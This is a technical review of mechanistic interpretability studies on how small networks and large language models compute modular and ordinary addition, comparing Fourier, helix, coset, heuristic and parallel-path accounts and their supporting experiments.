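The second paper does make a claim about how the networks compute their answers, but its most general conclusion is again more abstract. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all the networks compute one map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes. The pairs of inputs already form a torus and the answers a circle, so any network that adds correctly computes such a map. They also count the disc as a version of the torus because it is a linear projection of the torus, but this projection loses information. Pairs of opposite numbers are different points on the torus but all fall at the centre of the disc, so only a network with a disc needs other frequencies to tell them apart.

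*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses a simpler pair of mechanisms to show why the answer depends on the description. One adds by looking up a separate list of scores for each pair of inputs. The other uses a single list for all pairs and shifts it by *a* + *b*. Both can give the same predictions, but changing one entry in the lookup table affects one pair, while changing the shared list affects them all.

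Lžičař measures this by counting the independent ways that small changes to a mechanism can alter the predictions. Each list has *p* scores, but adding the same amount to all of them has no effect, so each list allows *p* − 1 independent changes. The lookup table therefore allows *p*²(*p* − 1) independent changes, and the shared rule allows *p* − 1. For a modulus of 59, these counts are 201,898 and 58.

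The number of independent changes depends on how a network is described as well as on the network itself. Lžičař trained small networks to add modulo 11 and counted 1,210 independent changes when every weight could vary, but only 10 in the same networks when changes had to be shared across all pairs. For moduli of 5 and 7, untrained networks gave the same counts as trained ones, so the count is not evidence of what a network has learned.

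Lžičař does not discuss Clocks and Pizzas, but the same reasoning applies to them. The Clock is an instance of the shared rule because its logits depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. The Pizza is not, because its logits also depend on *a* − *b*. A broader description, "a cluster of simple neurons with any combination of phases", includes both logit formulas. Neither description is wrong, but the broader one is better for predicting what neurons a new network will contain, and the narrower one for predicting which sums that network will get wrong when damaged.

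Interventions on intermediate steps can sometimes distinguish between descriptions. Lžičař used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, to build two networks that detect the same two-letter sequence by different steps. Lžičař then switched off known intermediate signals and tested which pairs of internal directions could account for the resulting change in outputs on new sequences. The pair that the compiler had used accounted for it almost perfectly. The other named pairs left a relative error of at least 0.67, although the best of 500 random pairs came within 0.06. At the final output, the random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. The compiler's pair also lost its advantage in three of the four intermediate cases when each candidate could mix its two directions freely.

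Most of the evidence that Models A and B share an algorithm comes from comparing shapes. Researchers could also test this by intervention, moving a point within the disc of one frequency cluster while keeping the inputs fixed. If both networks double the angle of that point, each should change its answer to the same predicted number.

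## Do the findings hold for arithmetic other than modular addition?

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on a circle, which suits modular addition unusually well. Researchers have also analysed small networks trained on other tasks, and their results help distinguish general findings about networks from those that depend on this circular representation.

### Groups and their matrices

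Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the same set. One member must change nothing when combined with any other, and every member must have one that undoes it. When three members are combined in a given order, the result must be the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. In addition modulo 12, adding zero changes nothing, and adding 5 undoes adding 7.

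The reorderings of a row of objects also form a group. Combining two reorderings means carrying out one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but starting with the last two gives CAB. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so a network that combines them has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, about as many as Nanda and colleagues' network has.

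In this branch of mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Multiplying the matrices for two members must give the matrix for the member produced by combining them. The table gives an example with three objects.

| Reordering | Rows of its matrix | Effect on (*x*, *y*, *z*) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | 0 1 0, 1 0 0, 0 0 1 | (*y*, *x*, *z*) |
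| Swap the last two | 1 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 0 | (*x*, *z*, *y*) |
| Swap the first two, then the last two | 0 1 0, 0 0 1, 1 0 0 | (*y*, *z*, *x*) |

These matrices all leave a list of equal numbers unchanged. For five objects, removing that uninformative direction reduces the 5 × 5 matrices to the 4 × 4 matrices of the "standard" representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, the "sign" representation, assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. For modular addition, the useful irreducible representations are mostly rotations of a circle, one for each frequency.

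### The matrix account

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a single algorithm for every finite group, with the Clock as a special case.

1. The embeddings turn the inputs *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. The ReLU layer multiplies the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combination *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the network multiplies by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is the logit.

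The trace of a matrix that reorders objects is the number of objects it leaves in place. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it returns all five objects to their original places, while undoing a wrong answer returns at most three, because no reordering moves just one object. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than this count, so the right answer scores 4 and wrong answers score at most 2.

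The study's main network has no attention. It looks up a separate embedding of 256 numbers for each input, joins the two and passes them through 128 neurons. After the network was trained on 40% of the pairs of permutations of five objects, 119 neurons used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign representation, and two were never active. The trace patterns of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only those patterns cut the loss by 70%. Removing the standard matrix of *ab* from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

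The evidence for step 2 was weaker. The matrix of *ab* accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. The researchers fully traced the multiplication only for the sign representation, where four neurons are enough to multiply 1s and −1s. They expected larger matrices to work similarly.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the reorderings of five and six objects, and the even reorderings of five. For each group they trained four networks of the same type and four one-layer transformers, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm.

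Networks learned different representations, much as they learn different frequencies in modular addition. Across 50 seeds on the five-object task, they most often learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

### The coset account

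Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects, and 100 networks with 256 neurons on reorderings of six. Almost every neuron's input from each reordering took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). With five objects, a typical coset is the 24 reorderings that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

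One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. Suppose the first reordering moves the object in place 5 to place *i*, and the second moves the object in place *j* to place 1. Together, the two reorderings move the object in place 5 to place 1 only if *i* = *j*.

1. The neuron receives 2*i* − 6 from the first reordering and 6 − 2*j* from the second. Its preactivation is therefore 2(*i* − *j*), which is zero exactly when the places match.
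2. After the ReLU, the neuron is active when *i* is greater than *j*. A partner with the opposite signs is active when *i* is less than *j*.
3. If either neuron is active, the combined reordering does not move an object from place 5 to place 1. The output weights then favour the answers that do not make this move.

There are 25 possible moves from one place to another. Ruling out the wrong ones leaves only one of the 120 possible answers, and no step involves multiplying matrices.

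Stander and colleagues measured how common these neurons were by comparing each neuron's variation within cosets to its overall variation. They tried all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects and all 1,455 for six. More than 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that showed no concentration left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

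They also explained why the logits had looked like traces. The number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place equals the number that end up where they started after applying *ab* and then undoing *c*. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern as one that multiplies matrices, so the fit to the logits cannot show which method the network uses.

Interventions gave the results expected of coset neurons. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs preserved it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to any mismatch, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

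### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, those networks cannot use exact cosets, though they could use the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before, so the interventions are weak evidence for the coset account.

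Wu and colleagues argued that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but not shown how they work together. They found that the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation of the permutations of four objects, these are four vectors in three dimensions that form the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

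The network also learns a fixed direction, and each vector has a height along it. In the example above, the heights would be −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. A complete circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors, and every neuron uses the same five heights.

This explains how one ReLU layer can find the answer without multiplying matrices. In effect, each neuron takes the difference between two heights and, if it is positive, subtracts it from the scores of all answers that make one particular move. The right answer has no penalty because the heights match in all five places. For a wrong answer, some heights differ, but the five differences add up to zero because the same heights appear on both sides. At least one difference is therefore positive, which lowers the answer's score.

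The penalty depends only on how an answer differs from the right one, not on which inputs produced it. So if a perfect version of the circuit gets one pair of inputs right, it gets every pair right, and a single run is enough to check it.

To test an account, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that followed it exactly and calculated the right answer's lead over the runner-up. They then calculated an upper limit on the difference between the real network's logits and the idealised ones. When the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must give the right answer. A good account should guarantee high accuracy with less computation than trying every input. They applied this test to 100 five-object networks with 128 neurons each.

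| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% average combines two very different groups, with the proof guaranteeing at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the neurons did not share a direction or that some pairs of vectors were missing. Networks without a shared direction had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on a poorer solution. Such departures from the account occurred in 45% of the five-object networks, 48% of networks trained on four objects, and 78% of those trained on even reorderings of five objects.

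A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. They did not build a separate proof for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

Their account does explain one of the puzzles in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Two representations of the five-object group use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The 6 × 6 representation, which networks never learned, would need 20 vectors and 400 neurons, far more than the network has.

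All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that used a single representation and were concentrated on cosets, so the two earlier teams' observations were compatible. The claim that every network uses the same algorithm has much less support, because as of the 2024 paper, the best account fully explained only about half of the networks.

### What carries over from modular addition

Several patterns from modular addition reappear in the reordering networks. Each neuron uses one representation, as a neuron in modular addition typically uses one frequency. Gromov's phase rule also has a counterpart. Within a representation, a small matrix of coefficients describes each set of a neuron's weights, and the matrix for the output weights is proportional to the product of the matrices for the two sets of input weights. Gromov's rule has the same form, because multiplying rotation matrices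 adds their angles. Wu and colleagues guessed this relation from Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition and then confirmed it in the weights.

In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's lead over other answers shrinks on some inputs. A complete circuit for composing permutations doesn't have this weakness, because it pairs every vector with every other, which makes the lead the same for all inputs. Clusters of neurons in modular-addition networks behave similarly only when the neurons' two phases vary independently.

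### Adding numbers stored in variables

A transformer can also learn modular addition as one step of a longer task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained one on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with 12 possible variables and a modulus of 59. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a feed-forward layer with 512 neurons. The researchers withheld about 30% of number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was withheld, the network also never saw *c* + 3 with *c* = 1. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on a test set of withheld pairs.

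The network first finds the numbers and then adds them.

1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable before it, and the equals sign picks up the two items to be added.
2. In the second attention layer, the equals sign looks for numbers labelled with the variables it needs and copies them. If an item is already a number, it copies that number directly.
3. The feed-forward layer adds the two numbers.

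The same feed-forward layer handles both kinds of input. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed the search and gave this layer the sum of the two numbers' vectors, it got 99.94% of all pairs right. They examined a neuron that closely matched the simple form, with one cosine for each number at frequency 11. In the isolated circuit, both numbers pass through the same weights, so a simple neuron's two waves must have the same phase, as in the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in transformers. Attention selects the numbers here, but it does not need to multiply their waves.

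The network learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps, before it could use variables reliably. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy, but at different times. The analysis of the internal mechanism covers only one run, and the published results show a match to a wave for only one neuron, so it is unclear how similarly the other neurons in the layer behave.

### Adding with images

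Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models to add modulo 23, using images of the handwritten letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives two letters and has to draw the letter that represents their sum.

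With a single image for each number, a one-layer model grokked and relied on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The attention layer contained separate waves for the two inputs. At the input to the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity, products such as cos *wa* cos *wb* dominated, in the combinations that the angle-addition identities require. These combinations explained 87 to 96% of the variance along the directions associated with the answer. Simple neurons would have contained only separate waves at this point, so the result is much closer to the original description of the Clock, in which attention multiplies the waves.

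With 256 images for each number, the same design failed to grok, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It grokked after they added a feed-forward layer before attention, and reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. The extra layer grouped different drawings of the same letter, which gave attention cleaner inputs. Toy models that receive symbols use a lookup table for this instead.

The circular arrangement of the answers was clear at the start of the 50 drawing steps and then gradually dissolved. To find out when the model was still calculating, the researchers replaced the partly drawn answer with a noisy image of a wrong letter. The model could correct the error early on, but never from step 20 onwards. Across several moduli and two sets of images, the point at which correction failed correlated closely with the point at which the wave structure broke down fastest (*R*² = 0.84). Someone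 who studied only the later steps could therefore miss the arithmetic.

Waves reappear in both the variable task and the image task, but attention plays a different part in each. Unlike ordinary addition, neither task requires carrying. In 38 + 27, a wave that repeats every ten numbers is enough for the last digit, because 8 + 7 = 5 (mod 10). The tens digit also depends on whether the units sum to ten or more, which cannot be determined from the last digit alone.

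## How do large language models add?

In ordinary addition, a model has to get the size of the answer right as well as its last digit. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can give only the last digit, because it has the same value at 55, 65 and 75. Several teams have studied how language models trained on ordinary text handle this, and they describe the mechanism variously as waves, a helix, a bag of heuristics and a set of parallel paths. In most of the experiments, each number was a single token and the model had to answer without writing out any working.

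### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion weights, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. (They are a different team from Zhong and colleagues, who proposed the Pizza.) They first trained the model further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

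They then converted each layer's output into logits to see which answers that layer favoured. Some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others raised the scores of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. Feed-forward layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. The logits could be written as sums of waves, which included long-period waves and a few strong short-period ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

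Long and short waves complement each other, much as different frequencies do in a toy model. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 gives 109 a score only 0.007% lower, so a little noise would hide the difference. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 gives 109 the lowest possible score, but it gives 110 the same score as 108.

To test whether the model relied on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. They separated short-period waves from long-period ones at a period of about ten.

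| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

They concluded that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out remainders. The claim about feed-forward layers estimating size is well supported, but the claim about attention is less clear. Removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the feed-forward layers must contribute to remainders too. Attention also brings the two inputs to the final position, so filtering its output may delete information about 15 and 93 as well as finished remainders. The result therefore doesn't show that attention multiplies waves as it does in the Clock.

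### What happens without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy and had no short waves in its embeddings or its layers' outputs. Its answers were often off by one, as one would expect from a network that only estimates size. GPT-2-small, with 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% from scratch. When the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings, froze them and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with all five seeds.

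The model trained from scratch had the same architecture and task as the pretrained model, but it learned a different mechanism. This casts doubt on the practice of training a small model from scratch as a stand-in for a large one. The one-layer networks that learn modular addition have a different task and far fewer weights, yet their waves look more like those of the pretrained model. A likely reason is that a network can get close to the right answer in ordinary addition by estimating its size, but this doesn't help in modular addition, where the inputs are arbitrary symbols.

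The experiment also suggests building toy models on top of pretrained embeddings as a remedy. It doesn't prove that the waves in those embeddings made the difference, since the embeddings also group numbers by size.

Models trained from scratch can also learn waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that these models learn circular representations when numbers span several tokens, because each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000. With single-token numbers, the result depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. A toy model of addition can therefore mislead simply because its numbers are split into tokens differently from those in a large language model.

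### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without training them further on sums. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J (6 billion weights) scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the residual stream at the token for a number *a* is approximately *C* · *B*(*a*), where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model and *B*(*a*) is a list of nine values:

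*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. The researchers call this structure a generalised helix because four circles share one line. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations. The researchers chose the fourth period, 100, partly for its strength and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

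"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix formula by patching. It changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the changed sum, replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix's approximation for the original number, and measured how much the logit for the original sum's answer rose.

| What they patched in | Rise in the correct logit, at the best layer |
|---|---|
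| The model's real activity | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. It is incomplete, though, since the principal components did better than the helix when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve *x* − *a* = 0.

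In principle, a model could add using only the line along which it represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an *R*² of 0.997 and added positions along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Telling neighbouring numbers apart on a line requires extreme precision, which is not needed on a circle of period 2 or 5.

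They divide GPT-J's calculation into four steps.

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

Just 20 of the 448 heads reproduced 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. With about 1% of the neurons kept and the rest replaced by their average activity, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The researchers then fitted a formula to each kept neuron's preactivations, using linear terms in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* and cosines of them at the four periods. Replacing the real preactivations with the formulas' values preserved roughly 75% of the neurons' performance.

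### Is the helix evidence of a Clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure with the Clock. This identification is weakest at step 3, because a Clock multiplies the waves of the two inputs and they say they could not isolate this calculation. They rely instead on the helix for *a* + *b* at the last token, which they call the crux of the algorithm.

That helix is weaker evidence of how the model adds than it seems. A model about to answer 65 has to represent 65 somehow, and if it represents numbers as helices, it will form a helix for 65 whatever method it used to add. The Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in *a* + *b*.

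In layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J, the neurons' preactivations depend mainly on separate waves in *a* and *b*, and from layer 19 mainly on waves in *a* + *b*. McCracken and colleagues found a similar order in small transformers, so most of the combining of *a* and *b* probably happens in GPT-J's feed-forward layers, as it seems to in the small networks. But the formula fitted to each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers and can mix four periods, so a good fit doesn't show that the neuron is simple. Measuring how the phases for *a* and *b* are related across neurons with the same period would show whether GPT-J's representation is closer to the disc of the Pizza algorithm or to a torus.

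Five of GPT-J's 20 important attention heads copy a finished *a* + *b* from earlier feed-forward layers to the logits. In a filtering test, such heads would seem to calculate remainders that they had only copied. This may explain Zhou and colleagues' evidence that attention calculates remainders, but it does not refute their claim, because the two teams studied different models.

The case for a Clock is weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. Patching in the helix for *a* + *b* had less effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses modified algorithms. They suspect the reason is its gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of values together. That would be surprising, because multiplication should make a Clock easier to build.

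### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe a slightly different arrangement, with separate ten-point circles for the units, tens and hundreds. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to place each digit of a number on its own circle. The probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%, and a probe for the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points almost always failed. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and Llama's groups up to three digits into one token, so the result does not depend on one way of splitting them.

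To test whether Llama used these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn. This should change the digit by five, so that 375 becomes 325. Llama produced exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, and came close in about half. A random replacement would have been exactly right about 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer, but the model must also have other information about the number.

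The digit circles and the helix may be partly the same thing. For two-digit numbers, the tens digit's circle moves by 36° at every multiple of ten, while the helix's period-100 circle covers the same 36° in ten small steps. Their angles never differ by more than 32.4°, so a probe trained to find one would probably also detect much of the other.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, and in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers, which seems incompatible with a Clock. The bag is a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

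One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond when an input is even, when the two inputs are the same, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. For 226 − 68, the first neuron favours 31 possible answers. A neuron for results ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons could distinguish between those three.

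Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit by patching, then tested it by replacing everything outside it with average activity. They compared the right answer's logit with the highest logit, scaling the score so that a model with every part averaged gets 0 and the intact model gets 1. The circuit scored 0.96. The score was still high when they kept only 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the model, about 1.5% of the total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic.

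The 0.96 comes from a test that kept the circuit's real activity, so it shows where the calculation happens but not how. It would have been just as high if the neurons had been parts of a Clock algorithm. It is also not an accuracy, because the model would not choose an answer with only 96% of the highest logit.

The evidence for the heuristics comes from ablations. Removing all the neurons assigned to one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic should apply, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that matched a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random from heuristics that did not match. These results are good evidence that the categories capture something about what the neurons do. However, the researchers chose the categories by looking at activation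 patterns, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on models.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" also tracks Pythia-6.9B through training, from the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic (step 23,000) to the last (step 143,000). The final heuristics accumulated gradually, and at each checkpoint those that had already formed accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of all heuristics. Nothing suggested that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the grokking networks, where a general solution displaced a memorised one. However, such a change could have happened before step 23,000.

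### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They used a replacement model, in which 30 million artificial features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the main connections by changing the features in the real model.

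For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that run side by side.

1. On the rough path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the nearest to 92.

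The model never has to carry a one, because the rough path estimates the sum using the full size of both numbers. The tens digit will be right as long as this estimate is within five of the true sum.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for a pair of digits a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A neuron whose preactivation is one contribution from each digit plus a constant cannot respond to all sums ending in 5 and no others. If its preactivation is positive for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, it must also be positive for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, because the preactivations for the first two sums have the same total as those for the last two.

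The lookup features are also active in text that contains no explicit sum. The one for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. The model thus reuses the same small calculation in very different contexts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) likewise found a shared set of arithmetic neurons for symbols, word problems and code in three Llama models.

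When asked how it had reached 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Nothing like this standard school method appeared in the traced features. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does the arithmetic.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim to know how common those mechanisms are.

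### Do these accounts conflict?

The accounts broadly agree that some components narrow down the size of the answer, others narrow down its remainder or last digit, and the model selects the right answer because it satisfies both constraints. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 plays the same role as a long wave, and one that responds to results ending in 8 plays the same role as several short waves combined. McCracken and colleagues' template for toy models also works by intersecting sets of candidate answers.

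Even the lookup table may be built from trigonometric neurons. A simple neuron of period 10 whose two cosines peak at 6 and at 9 has a preactivation of 2 when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits. With a high enough threshold, it responds only to that pair, so it acts as an entry in an addition table. Under Gromov's phase rule, the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, so the neuron would favour answers ending in 5. Anthropic's replacement model uses few features at a time, so its features are probably sharp like this even where the underlying neurons respond more smoothly.

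So "Clock", "heuristics" and "parallel paths" mostly describe one kind of mechanism at different levels of detail. The accounts still differ in how well they are supported and how much they explain. No one has shown that any of these models multiplies waves, as the strict Clock claim requires. The claim that there is no algorithm depends on what counts as one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism even for months and hours, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. However, some of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, such as the one for identical inputs, do not correspond to a wave in *a* + *b*, and the wave formulas left about a quarter of the neurons' performance in GPT-J unexplained.

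Researchers could better distinguish a smooth mechanism from a table by rotating one input's position on the period-10 circle by 18°, half the angle between neighbouring digits. A Clock should then score two neighbouring last digits equally, whatever the other input is. A table with sharply tuned entries should give both digits only weak scores.

A single model may also add in more than one way. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms that differ in reliability, and that several coalitions can each be enough for the same task. This account fits the addition results well, and it implies that finding a Clock in a model would not show that the Clock produced a particular answer.

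### What the mistakes reveal

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model reads the answer from the helix. A failure to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but they found that such answers were not significantly more common when the units summed to ten or more.

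The periods suggest why. The table gives the scores for 38 + 27, assuming for simplicity that all four waves have equal strength.

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 and 66 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 60 and 70 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 55 and 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

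The wrong two-digit answers that score highest are exactly 10 away from the correct one, because waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every 10. A network that adds modulo 113 can keep frequencies that each rule out wrong answers the others score highly, but a model that has learned base-ten periods has only the period-100 wave to do this. That wave can't separate 65 from 165, so the model also needs the linear component or a longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons affected the logits with a period of 200, which would separate the two.

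Errors are much less informative about models whose internals nobody has examined. Zhou and colleagues found that all the addition errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of ten, and took this as a sign of Fourier features. But any digit-by-digit method that gets only the tens digit wrong also produces an error that is a multiple of ten. Levy and Geva found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in sums of four to eight numbers affected only one digit.

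In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. They started with Wen and colleagues' explanation of addition errors, in which noise pushes a carry over a boundary and makes a digit wrong by one. This explanation did not transfer to multiplication. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted the error rate less accurately than a constant would.

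Qwen3.5-2B made a different kind of mistake. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, and they connect this with Fourier features. But a period-2 wave in the whole number gives only the parity of the units digit. For the tens digit, the model would need a wave of period 20 or a separate representation of each digit. The latter is plausible because Qwen models tokenise numbers digit by digit.

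The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which were both at about chance. The Llama and Gemma models got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been close to guessing. Bolton and colleagues did not examine any model's internals, but their results still give reason not to treat one model's errors as typical of language models in general.

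### How these models compare with today's

The studies of model internals used old and mostly small models. GPT-2-XL could add reliably only after extra training, GPT-J got nearly a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model when it appeared in 2024. Bolton and colleagues note that AI has since produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Commercial models often pass large calculations to a separate tool, and they can also write out intermediate steps, which most of these experiments did not allow.

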